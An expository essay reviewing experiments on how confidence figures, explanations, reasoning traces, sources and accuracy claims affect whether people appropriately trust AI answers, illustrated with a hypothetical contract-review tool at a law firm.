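Confidence figures should help people decide which answers to trust, because they vary from one answer to the next. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this on 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants predicted whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight attributes such as age and occupation. They gained five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

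An AI model that was right about 84 percent of the time helped the participants. Half of them also saw how often the model was right about similar people, in the form "N times out of 10". Some participants saw the model's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Some participants knew that the model lacked the person's marital status, the most important attribute. These three differences divided the participants into eight groups of nine.

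Seeing the model's confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust, so they trusted the model more when it was more confident. This was true even of people who had to hand over cases without seeing the model's predictions. But their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated trust only improves decisions if people know something that makes up for the AI's errors. The experiment had nine people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

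An invented example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the contract tool is right on 90 percent of the 70 clauses where it has high confidence and 60 percent of the 30 where it has low confidence, so it gets 81 of the 100 right. The lawyers accept the high-confidence answers and read the other 30 clauses themselves. The total stays at 81 if they are also right on 60 percent of those clauses, but rises to 87 if they are right on 80 percent. The confidence figure is equally good in both cases, so the gain depends on how well the lawyers handle the clauses where the tool has low confidence.

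Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The percentages that language models state are often much less accurate, so a lawyer who relied on them could skim wrong answers they might otherwise have caught. Subramani and colleagues showed that even a perfectly calibrated figure can be useless for choosing which answers to check.

### Wording and length

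Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence figure and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in three language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. They call the difference between the readers' calibration error and the models' the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse readers' confidence is than the models' at separating right answers from wrong ones.

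Readers who saw the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models had useful information about their own uncertainty that their wording did not convey.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used explanations whose wording expressed different levels of certainty. They then applied a rule that matched the explanation to the model's confidence, so that readers saw less certain wording when the model was less confident. This narrowed the calibration gap for all three models, although readers' confidence generally still had a higher error than the model's. The discrimination gap also narrowed, with very strong evidence in two of the three experiments (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate evidence in the third (6.48). A Bayes factor of 6.48 means that the data are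 about six and a half times as probable if the gap narrowed as if it didn't.

The researchers applied the rule to judgments people had already made, so they did not test how readers respond to a model that hedges only when it should. Over a few weeks, readers might learn to take such hedges more seriously, or stop noticing them.

The provider of the contract tool could use this method because it can access the model's internal probabilities. The law firm usually can't, but its own software could add "The tool gave different answers to this question" when answers to a repeated question differ.

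### Explanations that win people over

Explanations could help people by persuading them to accept right answers and by exposing wrong ones. Most of the evidence is for persuasion. In an experiment with 200 people, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision-making, reports no significant effect on relative self-reliance. The explanations influenced people who started out wrong but did not measurably help those who started out right to resist wrong advice.

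The type of explanation can affect both whether people accept right advice and whether they reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included examples with ones that only listed the important features of a case. For the contract tool, an example might be an earlier lease with a similar break clause. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher with examples than with features alone (a 99 percent interval). But relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation (a 95 percent interval). The intervals are wide, but the results suggest that examples made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

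*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates how explanations can appear to improve reliance without making people more discerning. Some participants saw a single AI recommendation that combined several kinds of input, and others saw separate advice for each kind. Adding an explanation raised the share of decisions that showed appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

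The gain is possible because advice is usually right more often than wrong. Suppose the contract tool is right on 80 of 100 clauses, and explanations make lawyers 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether or not it is right. They then follow four more right answers and one more wrong one, so appropriate reliance rises by 3 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully advertise this improvement even though the explanations also caused an extra mistake, so the firm should ask for separate results on wrong answers.

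Self-reported trust is unlikely to reveal whether an AI's explanations are faithful or helpful. In a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, people who saw answers one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose over the course of the experiment.

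### People who cannot check the answer

A lawyer can often check an AI model's explanation of a lease against the lease itself, but a client usually can't. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people in the client's position. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

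Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, a separate explanation that argued for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

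| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

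Palod and colleagues found a 21-point gap between the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers, both when people saw full reasoning and when they saw arguments on both sides. The gap was only 6 points when people saw the answer alone. Full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers than the answer alone did, without accepting more wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

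One-sided arguments were the only addition that raised acceptance of wrong answers, and people found them the most helpful. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 4-point rise with one-sided arguments and the 7-point fall with arguments on both sides could both be due to chance. Showing both sides is promising, but it needs a test with many more people.

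False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the answer-only group, false trust would be under 5 percent. A low figure can therefore result from the AI making few mistakes, even if people are bad at spotting them.

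Muddled reasoning may help people notice that an answer is wrong. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. However, people rated the explanations after judging the answers, so some may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

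The results also depended on what people already knew. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, people judged 64.0 percent of answers correctly with arguments on both sides, 51.8 percent with a summary and 47.4 percent with no explanation. On problems they could not solve, accuracy was similar with full reasoning (58.9 percent), a summary (57.0) and arguments on both sides (56.7). Summaries, which OpenAI and Anthropic usually use to show their models' reasoning, were therefore less useful on problems people thought they could solve with more time. These comparisons split groups that were already small, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

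### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets readers check a model's answer against text the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of sources and explanations in a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

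Kim and colleagues add that sources probably won't help if they are junk or the links are broken. Other research suggests a more serious problem, that people may be influenced by a source without opening it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, report from earlier studies that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and that their trust usually falls once they check the references. Voters on Search Arena similarly favored answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. Sources can therefore correct people's reliance or inflate it, depending on how many people open them.

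The contract tool's citations are easier to check because the source is usually the contract itself. If the tool cites clause 14.2 and displays the clause beside its answer, the lawyer can compare the two in seconds. The firm could record how often lawyers open the cited clause, and plant a few wrong citations in a practice session to see who notices.

Kim and colleagues found that contradictions within an explanation also made people rely less on wrong answers. If an explanation tells a lawyer that a tenant must give six months' notice and later says that three months is enough, the lawyer has a reason to check the lease. Developers who train their models to write more consistent text may therefore remove a useful warning, unless the answers also become more accurate.

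### When explanations helped

Explanations helped people considerably in a small study reported in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about trust between members of an online network, not trust in AI. It tests whether language models can predict how much one member trusts another, based on a diagram of who trusts whom. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions, each once without help and once with a language model's reasoning. The reasoning raised their accuracy by about 29 percent and their confidence by about 25 percent.

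Several features of the study probably contributed to this result:

- **No answer to copy.** The researchers hid the model's final answer so that participants had to read the reasoning and reach their own conclusion.
- **Evidence on the page.** The diagram contained the information that participants needed, so they could check each step against it.
- **An unfamiliar task.** The volunteers had some basic mathematics but no experience with such questions, so the reasoning could teach them a method.

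The design also favored the explanations in some ways. Each question appeared twice in a person's questionnaire, so seeing one version could have helped with the other. More importantly, the averaged results don't separate right reasoning from wrong, so they don't show whether wrong reasoning misled people. Some of the reasoning may have been wrong, since the models gave the right level of trust on only about 67 percent of questions in a larger sample from the same network.

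The result fits Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations help mainly when they let people verify an answer. A tool built on this idea could quote the break clause, set out the notice date and the conditions, and ask the lawyer for her own conclusion before showing its own. This would be slower, so the firm might use it only for clauses where a mistake would be expensive.

### Accuracy claims and documentation

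A buyer also sees figures that describe the whole system, such as a benchmark score or a claim that the tool is 95 percent accurate. Zhang and colleagues reported that, in several earlier studies, people trusted a model more when they saw a high accuracy figure, both in what they said and in how often they followed its advice. In one of these studies, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to detect deception in text with help from an AI. The AI was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people on their own. Accuracy figures and explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

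People's decisions still became more accurate because they had much to gain from following the AI. When a tool is 36 points better than its user, following it more often usually helps, even if the user doesn't know which answers are wrong. A lawyer who is about as accurate as her tool gains much less from following it more often, and would need to know which answers to doubt.

People sometimes rely too little on an AI even when they are told how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. If it was as accurate on the questions in the experiment, participants could have scored about 76 percent by copying it, but they scored 49.8 percent. The test statistics imply a sample of about 27, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants who were more confident in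 their own answers were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed. The odds of switching fell by about 42 percent with each extra point of confidence, so someone with a 50 percent chance of switching would have about a 37 percent chance if she were one point more confident.

Relying on one's own judgment when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right. But the subtitle of *Knowing About Knowing* refers to an "illusion of human competence" that can hinder appropriate reliance. A trainee who overestimates her knowledge of property law may ignore a tool that is better than she is, even if the firm displays its accuracy prominently.

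None of these experiments tested whether buyers read benchmark tables or training-data summaries before they sign a contract. Participants saw an accuracy figure because the researchers showed it to them. In ordinary use, people often don't check AI output at all. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and a survey by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content. Such answers are hard to interpret because checking matters much less for a birthday poem than for a lease.

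Ryser and colleagues ran an online survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 82 percent already knew that they can hallucinate. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a significant loss. The researchers consider the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, but recruiting through their university, LinkedIn and email probably reached more educated and more interested users than average.

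The survey also shows how a disclosure can change trust in the wrong way. One participant wrote that the survey's example of a hallucination cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given them. In Lee and See's terms, the example lowered this person's trust without improving its resolution, since they were no better at telling which answers to doubt. A more useful approach was to adjust trust to the situation, which about 11 percent said they did, for example by trusting an answer less when a mistake would matter. People can do this without knowing which answers are wrong, and it directs their checking to where it is most useful.

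### Whether more transparency leads to better-placed trust

Developers, regulators and researchers often assume that people will trust AI more appropriately if they know more about it. For a single answer from the contract tool, this requires five things:

1. The measure is right, which means that a confidence figure is well calibrated or an explanation is faithful.
2. The lawyer sees it.
3. She understands what it means.
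4. It distinguishes this answer from others, so that she has more reason to doubt a wrong answer than a right one.
5. She can act on it, by finding a better answer when she doubts the tool's.

The experiments suggest that different kinds of information fail at different steps:

| Information | Study | What held | What failed or remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Zhang and colleagues | The figures were right, and people's trust followed them (steps 1 and 3) | People probably knew too little that the model didn't (step 5) |
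| Default wording | Steyvers and colleagues | The models' internal confidence was better calibrated than readers' confidence (step 1) | The text did not convey it (step 2) |
| Explanations of advice | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | People responded to them (step 2) | They were no better at overriding wrong advice (step 4) |
| Explanations with examples | *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* | More people switched to right advice (step 2) | Fewer kept their own right answers (step 4) |
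| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | People may have rejected more wrong answers (step 4) | The groups were too small to be sure |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues | People relied less on wrong answers (step 4) | Bad sources may mislead those who don't open them (step 1) |
| Reasoning without the answer | Wang and colleagues | People could work through it themselves (step 5) | The effect of wrong reasoning is unknown (step 4) |
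| Stated accuracy | *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | The researchers told everyone the figure (step 2) | It is the same for every answer (step 4) |

The fourth step causes the most trouble. Even accurate information about a whole system fails at this step because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. One-sided explanations vary from answer to answer, but a language model can write convincing ones for both right and wrong answers.

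The experiments also make the second step look easier than it is. Participants usually had the information in front of them and little else to do, and they were sometimes paid for each right answer. A lawyer with 60 clauses to read before lunch has less reason to look at a percentage in the corner of the screen.

Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose the tool gets 20 of 100 clauses wrong, and its confidence figure is low for 12 of those. The lawyers notice the low figure for 9 of the 12, reread 6 of those clauses because of it, and find the right answer for 3. They correct only 3 of the 20 errors, even though the confidence figure was low for most of them.

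The firm would correct more mistakes by sending every clause that a lawyer doubted to a senior partner than by improving the figure. If the figure were low for all 20 mistakes, the lawyers would correct 5 instead of 3. If the firm kept the current figure and the partner always found the right answer, it would correct 6. The partner would also have to read some right answers that the lawyers doubted, so the firm would need to compare the cost of her time with the cost of the extra mistakes she would correct.

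The assumption that transparency improves trust is more plausible when the decision concerns the whole system. A firm choosing between two providers needs information that distinguishes them, such as how long each keeps confidential documents, and it can act on that information when it picks one. It doesn't need to know which clause either one will misread. Users can also benefit from documentation they don't read themselves. Elevator passengers rarely read the inspection report, but they benefit if an inspector reads it and can shut the elevator down. Disclosures about AI could work the same way if auditors or regulators check them and have the power to act on what they find.
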